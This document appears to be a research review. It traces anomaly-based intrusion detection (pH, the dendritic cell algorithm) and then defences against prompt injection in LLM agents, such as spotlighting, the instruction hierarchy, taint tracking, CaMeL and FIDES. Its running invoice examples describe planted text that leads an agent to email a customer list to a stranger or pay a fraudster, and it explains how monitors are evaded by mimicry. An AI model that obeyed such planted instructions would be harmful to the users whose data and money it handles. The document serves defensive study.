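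Invoice case C, in which a fraudster's account number replaces the supplier's, has the same structure. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the invoice, makes the payment and files the document, as it does with the honest invoice in case A. A monitor that checked only the order of tool calls would detect nothing unusual. Case C is also easier for the attacker than changing a value inside a running program, which requires a flaw in that program. The fraudster only has to put a different number on an invoice that the agent is supposed to read.

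### Values, program structure and static analysis

The obvious way to detect attacks on values is to include values in the profile. According to the 2008 review, Tandon and Chan combined rules about the order of calls with rules about their values. Their system detected attacks better but ran four to ten times more slowly. Kruegel and colleagues modelled only the values, such as the usual length of a file name and the characters in it. Their method was fast and worked well, mainly against attacks that overfill a program's memory with data.

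A profile of values still records only which values are usual, so it could not distinguish the fraudster's account number in case C from a real supplier's new one.

Other researchers made mimicry harder by recording more of the program's structure. Sekar and colleagues recorded where in the program's code each call came from, so an attacker has to imitate both the order of the calls and their locations. Their method caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than short sequences did, and it learned a stable profile about ten times faster. A later system also checked which functions were in progress at each call.

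A third approach, static analysis, works out the permitted sequences from the program's code before the program runs. It raises no false alarms because the monitor never flags a sequence that the code allows. It also has no training period during which an attack could become part of the profile. However, it can miss attacks that use legal but abnormal behaviour. For example, if an administrator forgets to switch off a debugging feature, an intruder can use it without raising an alarm because the code allows it. Observing the program in use would show that the feature is rarely needed, so some researchers combined static analysis with observation.

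It is hard to say which of these methods is best. One early comparison found that results depended more on the data than on the method, and Forrest and colleagues warned that researchers could easily skew such comparisons by choosing particular recordings.

### Slowing down a suspicious program

Intrusion detectors of the 1990s could cut connections or shut programs down, but administrators seldom allowed this because a false alarm could lock out a legitimate user. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) argued that false alarms are inevitable and that a defence should ensure they do little harm. They built a system called pH, short for "process homeostasis", named for the continual small adjustments that living things make to keep their internal state stable.

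pH is an extension of the Linux operating system that monitors every running program. It counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were abnormal. If that number, n, is above zero, pH delays the next call, whether or not that call is itself abnormal, by

delay = f × 2^n

where f is a setting and the delay is in hundredths of a second. In the tests f was 4, so one abnormal call led to delays of 0.08 seconds and four led to delays of 0.64 seconds. Twelve would delay every call by nearly three minutes. A user would hardly notice the response to an isolated oddity, but a cluster of them brings the program almost to a halt.

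Somayaji and Forrest tested pH on three attacks that gave an intruder full control of the computer. One exploited a flaw in Linux through sendmail and produced 47 abnormal calls in a single process. The resulting delays lasted at least two hours, which effectively stopped the attack. The other two attacks, a hidden password and a memory flaw in a remote login program, produced only five and four abnormal calls. Delays slowed these intruders but still let them in. pH stopped them only when it also refused to let a suspicious program start another program. This second response had no effect on the sendmail attack, so pH needed both to stop all three.

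Delays therefore work best against attacks that need many calls. The hijacked agent in case B needs only one call to email the customer list to a stranger, so a short delay would not prevent the loss.

Monitoring every program slowed the computer only slightly. Compiling the Linux kernel, a demanding task, took about 4% longer, and the frame rate of a video game barely changed. False alarms were a bigger problem. On the researchers' own computers, pH slowed down harmless programs such as desktop clocks when someone moved a window. When it slowed down the program that controls the screen, it could freeze the whole session. pH could also learn an attack as normal behaviour, and an attacker could provoke harmless but unusual behaviour to make pH slow down a program that people needed.

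### Primary Response

Hofmeyr founded a company, later called Sana Security, to sell a detector based on this research. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Modeling Intrusion Detection on Biology* (2003) describes the company's product, Primary Response, which learned the usual behaviour of a customer's applications over a couple of days and then raised an alarm when they departed from it. Sana said the product reduced false alarms, but the article gives no measurements.

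By 2008 Primary Response no longer relied on abnormality alone. According to Forrest and colleagues, its first layer stopped attackers from inserting code into a program, which also ruled out mimicry attacks. The second layer blocked abnormal calls that affected files, instead of delaying them as pH did, and checked the values passed with those calls as well as their order. The designers chose file operations partly because most applications cope better when these fail than when other calls do, so a mistaken block was less likely to crash a program.

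The antivirus company AVG bought Sana in January 2009, as Virus Bulletin's *AVG acquires Sana Security* (2009) reported. Computerworld's *AVG acquires behavioural detection security company* adds that Sana had 14 employees and that AVG planned to build the technology into its paid products. Behavioural detection was meant to supplement the usual search for known malicious code, which had trouble keeping up with the number of new variants.

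### What had lasted by 2008

In their review, Forrest and colleagues called system-call monitoring the most mature application of biological principles to computer security. They did not expect system calls to remain an active research topic indefinitely, because attacks and defences would move to other parts of the computer. They thought five design principles might last longer:

- Use a general mechanism that covers many kinds of attack.
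- Adapt as the protected system changes.
- Work without constant human supervision.
- Respond in proportion to the evidence.
- Vary the defence from one computer to another.

They wrote that other researchers had widely adopted only the last of these. Adaptation and proportionate response were still controversial, and researchers had largely ignored the first and third.

They also valued the simplicity of the original experiment. They started with plain sequences of calls, expecting to need something more elaborate, and ended up studying why the simple version worked. Because they published their data and software, other groups could repeat the experiments and look for weaknesses, as Tan and Maxion did.

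The 1996 paper received a Test of Time award in 2020 from a leading security conference, according to ASU News' *Forrest and co-authors discuss a paper’s impact 24 years on* (2020). The same conference honoured later work by the security researcher Robin Sommer on using machine learning to detect abnormal behaviour. IT Security Guru (2020) quotes Sommer as saying that the challenges for defenders who try this "remain largely the same today".

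## Intrusion detection from danger signals

The detectors built by Forrest's group reacted to anything unfamiliar, and a person then had to check whether it was harmful. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (Aickelin and Cayzer, 2002) proposed looking for signs of harm instead. Artificial immune systems are algorithms modelled on parts of the immune system. Most earlier ones for detecting intrusions followed Burnet's theory, and Aickelin and Cayzer wanted to base one on Matzinger's.

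### Why they turned to danger

Researchers turned to danger signals partly because negative selection scaled poorly. Kim and Bentley had found that it needed far too many detectors on real traffic, and Aickelin and Cayzer thought it inefficient, if not impossible, to map all of self or all of nonself in a large, changing system. Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues (2003) added in *Danger Theory* that even a complete map would be a poor guide, because only a minority of nonself is harmful and some self does damage, as when an employee attacks the system. Researchers also wanted fewer false alarms, because detectors of the time produced so many alerts that security staff had to ignore most of them.

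Under the new proposal, danger signals would trigger a response instead of nonself. The 2002 paper listed some candidate signals: memory use that is too low or too high, inappropriate disk activity, files that change unexpectedly often, and programs that end abnormally. It also listed the presence of nonself, which therefore remained one clue among several.

A danger signal shows that something is wrong but not what caused it. In the body, the possible causes are the antigens near the injured cell. Aickelin and Cayzer suggested that in a computer, "near" could mean close in time, so the possible causes would be whatever was active around the time of the signal.

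The 2003 paper set out the plan for the Danger Project, in which computer scientists worked with immunologists who ran experiments on dendritic cells. It divided alerts into two groups, named after two ways a cell can die. "Apoptotic" alerts come from actions that could be innocent but could also prepare an attack, such as checking which computers run a vulnerable service. "Necrotic" alerts come from the damage done by a successful attack. The planned system would link the two by type, so it would treat any kind of probe as possible preparation for the damage that followed. A detector that matched an exact sequence of steps might miss the connection if the attacker probed the network with a different tool than usual.

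The biological labels are only loose analogies. Apoptosis calms the immune response in the body, but in intrusion detection an apoptotic alert counts as further evidence of an intruder. The project's eventual algorithm returned to the biological role and used signs of normal operation to suppress alarms.

Immunologists were still arguing about the danger theory, but Aickelin and Cayzer wrote that whether it was true of the body was "of little importance to us". Aickelin and colleagues likewise expected their system's success not to depend on whether immunologists accepted the theory. This is reasonable, since a detector's value depends on how well it works on computers. For the same reason, a working detector would not support Matzinger's theory, and evidence for danger signals in mice is no evidence that the detector works.

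### The dendritic cell algorithm

The project's best-known result is the dendritic cell algorithm, which Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer (2010) explain in *Detecting Danger*. It takes in a stream of signals, which are measurements of the computer's state, and a stream of "antigens", which in the security experiments were process identifiers, the numbers an operating system gives to running programs. The algorithm uses the signals to classify a period as dangerous or not, and the identifiers to trace the danger to a program.

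Someone who knows the system must first sort the signals into four categories:

- PAMP signals are confident signs of something abnormal, such as a burst of network errors. The name stands for pathogen-associated molecular patterns, the microbial patterns of Janeway's theory.
- Danger signals are measurements that rise during an attack but can also rise at other times, such as the number of packets (small units of data) the computer sends each second.
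- Safe signals are confident signs of normal operation.
- Inflammation is a general sign of distress that amplifies the other three but cannot cause an alarm by itself.

The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Each time a monitored program makes a system call, a copy of its process identifier goes into a shared store.
2. A population of artificial cells, usually 100, samples the store. About once a second, each cell collects some identifiers and reads the current signals.
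3. Each cell keeps three running totals. One measures how much signal of any kind it has received. The "mature" total measures evidence of danger, and the "semi-mature" total measures evidence of safety.
4. When the first total passes the cell's migration threshold, the cell stops sampling. If its mature total is higher than its semi-mature total, it labels every identifier it has collected as dangerous. Otherwise it labels them all safe.
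5. The cell is then emptied and starts again.
6. At the end, each program receives a score between 0 and 1, the share of its collected identifiers that cells labelled dangerous.

*Articulation and Clarification of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross, 2009), first presented in 2006, describes a version in which the mature output gives PAMP signals a weight of 2, danger signals 1 and safe signals −3. A strong safe signal can therefore cancel a lot of apparent danger. The PAMP signal, modelled on Janeway's theory, counts twice as much as the danger signal, modelled on Matzinger's.

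Greensmith and colleagues based the weights on laboratory observations of dendritic cells, then adjusted them in tests. There is no obvious reason why proportions that suit living cells should suit network traffic, and they present the weights as a guideline that users may change.

Cells have different migration thresholds, so they cover different lengths of time. A cell with a low threshold reports quickly and links a program closely to the signals at that moment. One with a high threshold averages signals over a longer period, which smooths out brief disturbances. The algorithm never examines what a program is or which calls it makes, and *Detecting Danger* compares the method to "guilt by association".

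### A worked example

The original algorithm involves many random choices. Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, removed them and kept only a danger signal D and a safe signal S. Each second, every cell receives the same two values:

csm = S + D

k = D − 2S

The algorithm assigns identifiers to the cells in turn. Each cell has a lifespan, which replaces the migration threshold. The cell subtracts csm from its remaining lifespan and adds k to a running total. When the lifespan falls to zero or below, the cell labels its identifiers dangerous if the total is positive and safe if it is negative, then starts again.

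Suppose there are two cells, A with a lifespan of 50 and B with a lifespan of 100. A mail program is running, and a network scanner starts in second 2.

| Second | D | S | csm | k | Cell A collects | Cell B collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 | −70 | mail | mail |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 | scanner | scanner |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 40 | scanner | scanner |
| 4 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 35 | scanner | mail |

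Cell A uses up its lifespan every second, so it labels its identifier safe in second 1 and dangerous in seconds 2, 3 and 4. Cell B uses up its lifespan every two seconds. Its total for seconds 1 and 2 is −70 + 20 = −50, which is safe, and its total for seconds 3 and 4 is 40 + 35 = 75, which is dangerous.

The cells collected the scanner's identifier five times and labelled it dangerous four times, so its score is 0.8. The one safe label came from cell B, whose first total included the quiet first second. The mail program's identifier was labelled dangerous one time out of three, so its score is 0.33. It received that label only because the program was running at the same time as the scanner.

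The score ignores how strongly each cell leaned. Greensmith and Aickelin therefore added a second score, the average k total over all of a program's identifiers. In this example, it is 24 for the scanner and −15 for the mail program.

A user still has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. For the first kind of score, Greensmith and Aickelin used the ratio of danger to safe signals, which was 0.69 in their recording. In this example the ratio is 145 to 60, or about 2.4. No score can exceed 1, so their rule would flag nothing, even though the scanner was active most of the time.

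They also tested delays between the two streams. When the signals arrived after the system calls, the algorithm still classified programs correctly with delays of up to almost ten seconds, and it worked best with a delay of two to four seconds. When the signals arrived first, it made serious mistakes, because a cell that has just restarted has no record of earlier signals. The method therefore suits effects that follow their cause within seconds.

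### The port-scan experiment

A port scan contacts many addresses on a network to find out which computers and services respond. It does no damage itself, but intruders often use it to choose a target. In the 2006 experiments, Greensmith and colleagues tried to detect a scan by monitoring the computer that was sending it, as if an intruder had already taken over that computer.

The experiment used 30 recorded sessions, each with a remote login. In ten attack sessions, the program nmap scanned 1,020 addresses. In ten normal sessions, the user transferred a 2.5 MB file to another computer. The ten control sessions had no activity beyond the login. The PAMP signal was the number of "destination unreachable" errors per second, which rises when a scan tries unused addresses. The danger signal was the number of packets sent per second. The safe signal was high when this rate was steady and low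 when it changed quickly.

The experimenters then swapped signals on purpose to find out how much their choice of categories mattered. The table gives the average scores.

| Program | Session | Intended signals | PAMP and danger swapped | PAMP and safe swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Attack | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Terminal showing the scan's output | Attack | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Command shell | Attack | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
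| Remote-login program | Attack | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| File-transfer program | Normal | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

With the intended signals, any alarm threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 separated the scan from the harmless programs in the attack sessions. Every program in the control sessions scored zero. Swapping the PAMP and danger signals made little difference, since both count as evidence of danger. Swapping the PAMP and safe signals made the detector fail, because an idle computer produces a constant safe signal, which the cells now processed as a sign of attack. Every program in the normal sessions then scored 1.

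In another run, the team used only the PAMP signal and limited each cell to one identifier. Three of the ten attack sessions produced too few errors for any cell to finish. In the other seven, every program scored 1, because without a safe signal nothing can lead a cell to label a program safe.

The experiment showed that the algorithm could identify the responsible program when its signals were well chosen. It gave weaker evidence that the algorithm could avoid false alarms, because the only harmless activity tested was one small file transfer. The team had also chosen the error count as a signal because scans cause such errors, so the result does not show that the algorithm could detect an attack nobody had anticipated.

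### A scan while the user is working

*Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) describes a harder test. A SYN scan starts connections without completing them, so it leaves no trace in ordinary system logs. Greensmith and Aickelin recorded two sessions of about two hours, each with a scan of 254 addresses. In the passive session, the computer did almost nothing else, as if the scan were running at night. In the active session, a user was also browsing the web, downloading files, chatting and receiving email.

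They used seven signals this time, including a count of refused or broken-off connections and a safe signal based on average packet size. In the passive session, the scanner scored above 0.5 early in the scan. Its score then fell while the scan was still running, because the scan had slowed so much that the signals hardly changed.

In the active session, the scanner and Firefox had the same average score, 0.16. Greensmith and Aickelin concluded that the algorithm apparently could not separate a harmful program from a harmless one running at the same time. The mail program in the worked example had the same problem on a smaller scale. The signals describe the whole computer, so programs can receive different scores only if they are active at different times.

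They hoped to solve this by also counting how many identifiers each program contributed. The scanner accounted for nearly 90% of them when it was most active, and Firefox for less than 10%. But this count mainly measures how many system calls a program makes, so a detector that relied on it would flag a busy backup program and miss a slow, careful intruder.

Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin, in *The DCA*, applied a self-organising map, an established method that groups similar data, to recordings of SYN scans. Its results were comparable to those of the dendritic cell algorithm, and both methods raised false alarms about the same programs. So the fault may lie partly in the signals, and no method of combining them could fix that part.

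### Were these signals of harm?

None of the signals in the port-scan experiments measured damage. Sending many packets does not hurt a computer, and neither does an error message about an unused address. The researchers chose these measurements because they expected a scan to change them. For example, one of the safe signals in the SYN-scan study was based on the average packet size, which falls to about 40 bytes during such a scan from 70 to 90 bytes in normal use. This signal relies on a description of a known attack, which immune-inspired detectors were supposed to work without.

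In other applications, the "danger" signal had even less to do with harm. The algorithm's first test, in *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomoly Detection* (2010), used measurements of cells from possible breast tumours and took the measurements that varied most across the dataset as danger signals. In *The Suitability of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Robotic Security Applications*, Oates (2010) put the algorithm on a robot that patrolled an office and was meant to notice people, and used the robot's uncertainty about its own position as the danger signal. None of the 25 settings he tried beat a random classifier on missed events, though his scoring also penalised late alarms. Aickelin and Cayzer had warned in 2002 that "danger" was an emotive word and that the signal might have nothing to do with danger.

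Uric acid, one of the body's danger signals, escapes because a cell has been injured, whereas the packet rate can rise when nothing has gone wrong. Even if both signals are indirect, only uric acid depends on damage. The 2003 plan included signals that depend on damage, namely necrotic alerts for damage from a successful attack, but the port-scan experiments did not use any.

In the terms used for agents, the tested algorithm was closer to a task test than to a harm test, because it relied mainly on normal behaviour, with some signatures of known attacks added. Its most heavily weighted signal, the safe signal, counted steady behaviour as evidence of safety, which resembles Grossman and Paul's theory of sudden change more than Matzinger's. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well a detector would work if it measured real damage.

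Indirect signs have the advantage that they can appear before the damage, but they must be related to the harm. In invoice case B, the email with the customer list would barely affect the packet rate. Even if it did, the algorithm could only identify the agent's process, which also does the user's legitimate work.

### What the algorithm computes

In the deterministic version, a cell labels its identifiers dangerous when its total danger signal is more than twice its total safe signal. On a graph with danger on one axis and safety on the other, this rule is a straight line separating "dangerous" from "safe". This makes it a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of method in machine learning.

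Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showed mathematically that the signal-processing part of the algorithm is a collection of linear classifiers with parallel boundaries. Adding cells therefore cannot produce a curved or bent boundary, and Stibor and colleagues concluded that the algorithm's use on more complex problems is "highly limited". Aickelin and Cayzer's first example of a danger signal is memory use that is too low or too high, which no single cut-off can separate from normal use. Someone has to convert the measurement into a distance from the usual level before the algorithm can use it. The weights are also fixed in advance, so the algorithm cannot learn a better boundary from data.

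Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin (2013) replied in *Theoretical Formulation and Analysis of the Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* that the algorithm is more than a collection of linear classifiers. In their view, the weighted sums only show whether a period was abnormal, and the classification comes from linking those periods to possible causes across the whole population of cells. They are right that a linear classifier alone would not name a suspect program. But the limitation remains, because each cell still uses a straight line to decide whether a period was dangerous. If that decision is wrong, the algorithm mislabels whatever was running at the time, even if it matches programs to periods accurately.

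*Quiet in Class*, by Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues (2013), tested some parts of the dendritic cell algorithm separately. Two of the algorithm's inventors, Greensmith and Aickelin, were co-authors. The paper compared the algorithm with a linear support vector machine, which learns the best dividing line from labelled examples. Two further versions averaged the machine's output over time, one over periods of fixed length and the other over periods whose length varied with the strength of the signal, as it does for a dendritic cell.

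They ran all of these on 100 artificial datasets. In each, normal and abnormal data alternated in four long blocks, and the two kinds ranged from completely overlapping to clearly separate. From worst to best, the results were:

1. the support vector machine alone
2. the dendritic cell algorithm
3. the support vector machine with variable stretches
4. the support vector machine with fixed stretches

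The algorithm beat the plain support vector machine, probably because it averages over time, which cancels out random noise when normal and abnormal periods are long. But a standard classifier with ordinary averaging did even better, and the algorithm's distinctive method of averaging over stretches of varying length worked worse than using fixed ones. Gu and colleagues warned that "fixing" the algorithm "will eradicate it entirely" if standard parts keep outperforming the originals.

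The experiment used artificial data and did not test the use of process identifiers or of many cells with different lifespans, so it does not settle whether the feature the 2013 reply relies on is useful. In his thesis, Oates similarly expected traditional machine learning to outperform the algorithm as it stood, but thought its ability to filter out noise made it worth modifying.

### Larger data and practical use

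The algorithm solved the computing problem that made negative selection impractical, because it does not generate detectors. According to Greensmith and Aickelin, an earlier version classified 13 million identifiers in under 100 seconds. Gu and colleagues proved that the computing time grows, in the worst case, with the square of the amount of data. If the program analyses its results in small batches instead of all at the end, the time grows only in proportion to the data.

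Using danger signals avoids the computation needed to map self or nonself, but an expert has to work out in advance which measurements an attack will disturb, and in which direction. The signals that worked for the simple scan of 2006 had to be revised and extended for the SYN scan, and a different kind of attack might need others again.

Researchers also tried the algorithm on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), wireless sensors and the scheduling of computer processes, and reported promising results. The port-scan detector could run in real time on the computer it monitored. But in 2013, ten years after the plan for the Danger Project, Gu and colleagues still described an automated detector that could adapt while in operation as a future goal.

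## Defending agents by the origin of their inputs

A developer who wants an agent to judge text by its origin can train the model to do so or have software outside the model make the decision. Training makes the agent less likely to obey text from untrusted sources and has little downside for the user, but it doesn't guarantee that any attack will fail. Outside software can guarantee this for certain attacks, but it also makes the agent fail at some tasks it used to complete.

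### Marking outside text

The simplest defences change only the input. A developer can put tags around each tool result, or repeat the user's request after it (sandwich prompting). Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, is a more thorough form of marking. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) lists three versions of it, called delimiting, datamarking and encoding. Delimiting places markers at the start and end of the outside text. Datamarking repeats a marker throughout the text, for example between words, so that even a sentence deep inside a long document carries it. Encoding converts the text into a code that the model can read but is unlikely to mistake for a request. The developer's standing instructions explain the marks and tell the model not to obey any text that carries them.

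Marking works with any model, including one that a company rents. It makes planted text less likely to pass as a legitimate instruction, but the model can still ignore the marks. Neelou and colleagues note that protection therefore varies between models.

### Training on separate channels

StruQ, short for structured queries, uses software to put the user's instruction and the outside data into separate fields of a fixed format. The developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on selected examples, until it follows only the instruction field. SecAlign trains the model on a mixture of harmless and attacked inputs to prefer the answer that serves the user over one that obeys the injection. Its developers have since built this training into a complete model, Meta SecAlign.

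Neelou and colleagues object that such training is expensive and that developers have to repeat it as attacks change. A company that uses another firm's model can't do it. However, *INFUSE* (2026) tested three defences on a coding agent, two outside the model and one trained into it, and only the trained one measurably reduced successful attacks.

### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers also proposed in 2024, ranks sources instead of separating instructions from data. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest priority, as the system message from the model's maker, the developer, the user, and tool results. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

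Guo and colleagues define the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

The model therefore follows a lower-ranking instruction whenever it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. This gives the right result in invoice case E, where the supplier's request about the payment reference conflicts with no other instruction. In case B, however, the agent can both pay the invoices and email the customer list to a stranger, so on a literal reading the two instructions are compatible and it should carry out both. To prevent this, the developer has to add a higher-ranking rule, such as a ban on following instructions in documents. But that ban would outrank the user's instructions, so it would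 also cancel the permission the user gave in case E.

Guo and colleagues trained the model to follow the hierarchy using simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as always answering in a certain format. For each task, an attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tests it, and revises it a limited number of times. The trained model receives a reward for each response that follows the higher-ranking rule. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

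This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On attacks by human testers, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, and it reached the top of an internal OpenAI test of fixed injections against agents. Its score on conflicts between the system message and the developer stayed at 86%. Its ordinary chat answers became slightly worse, beating those of the older model o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

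*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that trains the model to work out which instruction ranks higher before it acts. The training used only conflicts between system and user messages, so it is not a direct test of how the model treats tool results.

### Why training gives no guarantee

Current models resist nearly all of the standard attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 0.2% of AgentDojo's injected instructions succeeded against an agent with no added defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their tests. They warn that this does not make it immune, since stronger attacks in a large public competition have had some success against every leading model.

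Such figures measure how often a model fails on one set of attacks. A guarantee would have to cover every text an attacker could write, including texts unlike anything in the training data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to adversarial examples in image recognition, which are pictures altered to fool a model. Researchers have worked on those for more than a decade without solving them.

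Hardware enforces a barrier between an operating system's core and ordinary programs. O'Reilly points out that a language model has no such barrier. Training makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but it can't reduce the probability to zero for every possible text.

### Labels and taint

Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, attaches a label to each piece of data. Software checks the labels before the data can affect anything important. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, or who could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read it.

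Labels combine by fixed rules. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Carla may then read a summary of both. If the labels list possible writers instead, the summary's label includes all four people, because any of them could have influenced it. With only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. Untrusted data is called tainted, and taint tracking means using software to follow it from value to value.

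Costa and colleagues then apply two rules to tool calls:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of action and all its details come from trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people whom the data's label permits to read it.

Neither rule depends on whether a text looks like an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. But an ordinary agent can do very little under these rules. Once the invoice agent read one email from outside the company, its whole input would be tainted and it could not make any payments.

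In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern as a way around this. One model makes the decisions and never sees untrusted text. Another reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, combines Willison's two models with taint tracking. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it runs a task:

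1. A planner writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. The planner is a model that sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables, whose contents the planner never sees.
3. If a step requires someone to read and understand a text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set form, such as a name or an email address.
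4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the security rules. These are short programs that examine the tool, the details of the call and the tags, and then allow or refuse the call.

Keeping the planner away from the data prevents outside text from adding an action to the program. The tags are needed because outside text can still change the data inside an action. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. Planted text in the email cannot change the subject or body of the agent's message, but it could change the address, so the address stays tagged as untrusted.

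### The invoice task under CaMeL

For the request to pay this month's invoices and file them, the planner might write:

```
invoices = search_mail("invoice", this_month)
for invoice in invoices:
    bill = quarantined_model("find account and amount", invoice)
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
    save_file(invoice, "Invoices")
```

In case B, only the quarantined model reads the hidden order to email the customer list. That model can't send email, and the program contains no step that sends it. The order in case D fails for the same reason, although it comes from the company's own folder. In CaMeL, only the user's request determines the plan, so a document can't add steps even if it comes from a trusted folder.

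Case C depends on the rules in step 5. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule forbidding any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. This rule would stop the payment to the fraudster, but also the honest payment in case A, whose details are just as tainted. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the program against such rules before it runs. It would reject the program above before the agent had opened the mailbox, and request a different one from the planner.

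The planner could instead take the account number from the company's register of suppliers. This still fails under strict taint tracking. The program looks up the account by the supplier's name, which comes from the invoice, so the account number is also tainted. The company would have to make an explicit exception for the register. A forged invoice could then determine which registered supplier the agent pays, but could not direct the money to an account outside the register.

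CaMeL does not help in case F. The user orders the deletion, so the planner includes it.

### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's planner must write a complete program before the agent reads any of the data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that would taint the model's input, FIDES stores that data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model receives all other data directly. It can use the variable's name to pass a hidden email to another tool, or have a quarantined model summarise the email into a new variable.

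Sometimes the model needs information from the hidden text to choose the next step. For example, a user may ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and then show the agent the answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can hardly fit an instruction into a single yes or no, so the rules may allow the agent to act on the answer. A second query extracts the date and the participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

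### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with today's models. They recommend narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it, and describe six ways to build them.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own prompt |
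| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The deciding model handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
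| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply, if it is in the retrieved data |

The paper's example of map-reduce is close to the invoice task. An agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. If a separate model checks each file and answers only yes or no, a malicious file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a false invoice.

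Context minimisation deals with a different problem, injections in the user's own prompt. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add text meant to get a large discount. If the system turns the request into a database search and then deletes the customer's words before replying, the added text can't influence the reply.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the number of successful injections, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

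| Set-up | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with taint checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without FIDES's variables. The variables raised task completion from 37.5% to 52.5% in banking and more than doubled it in Slack. Travel was the exception because the rules already allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding the data only confused the model.

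The zeros are partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will appear.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models. They adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent assigns parts of each task to specialised agents. They also switched off the rules in step 5, so the results measure the effect of separating the planner from the data. Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, also controls what agents pass to one another. Each figure is the attack success rate over 949 attempts.

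| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

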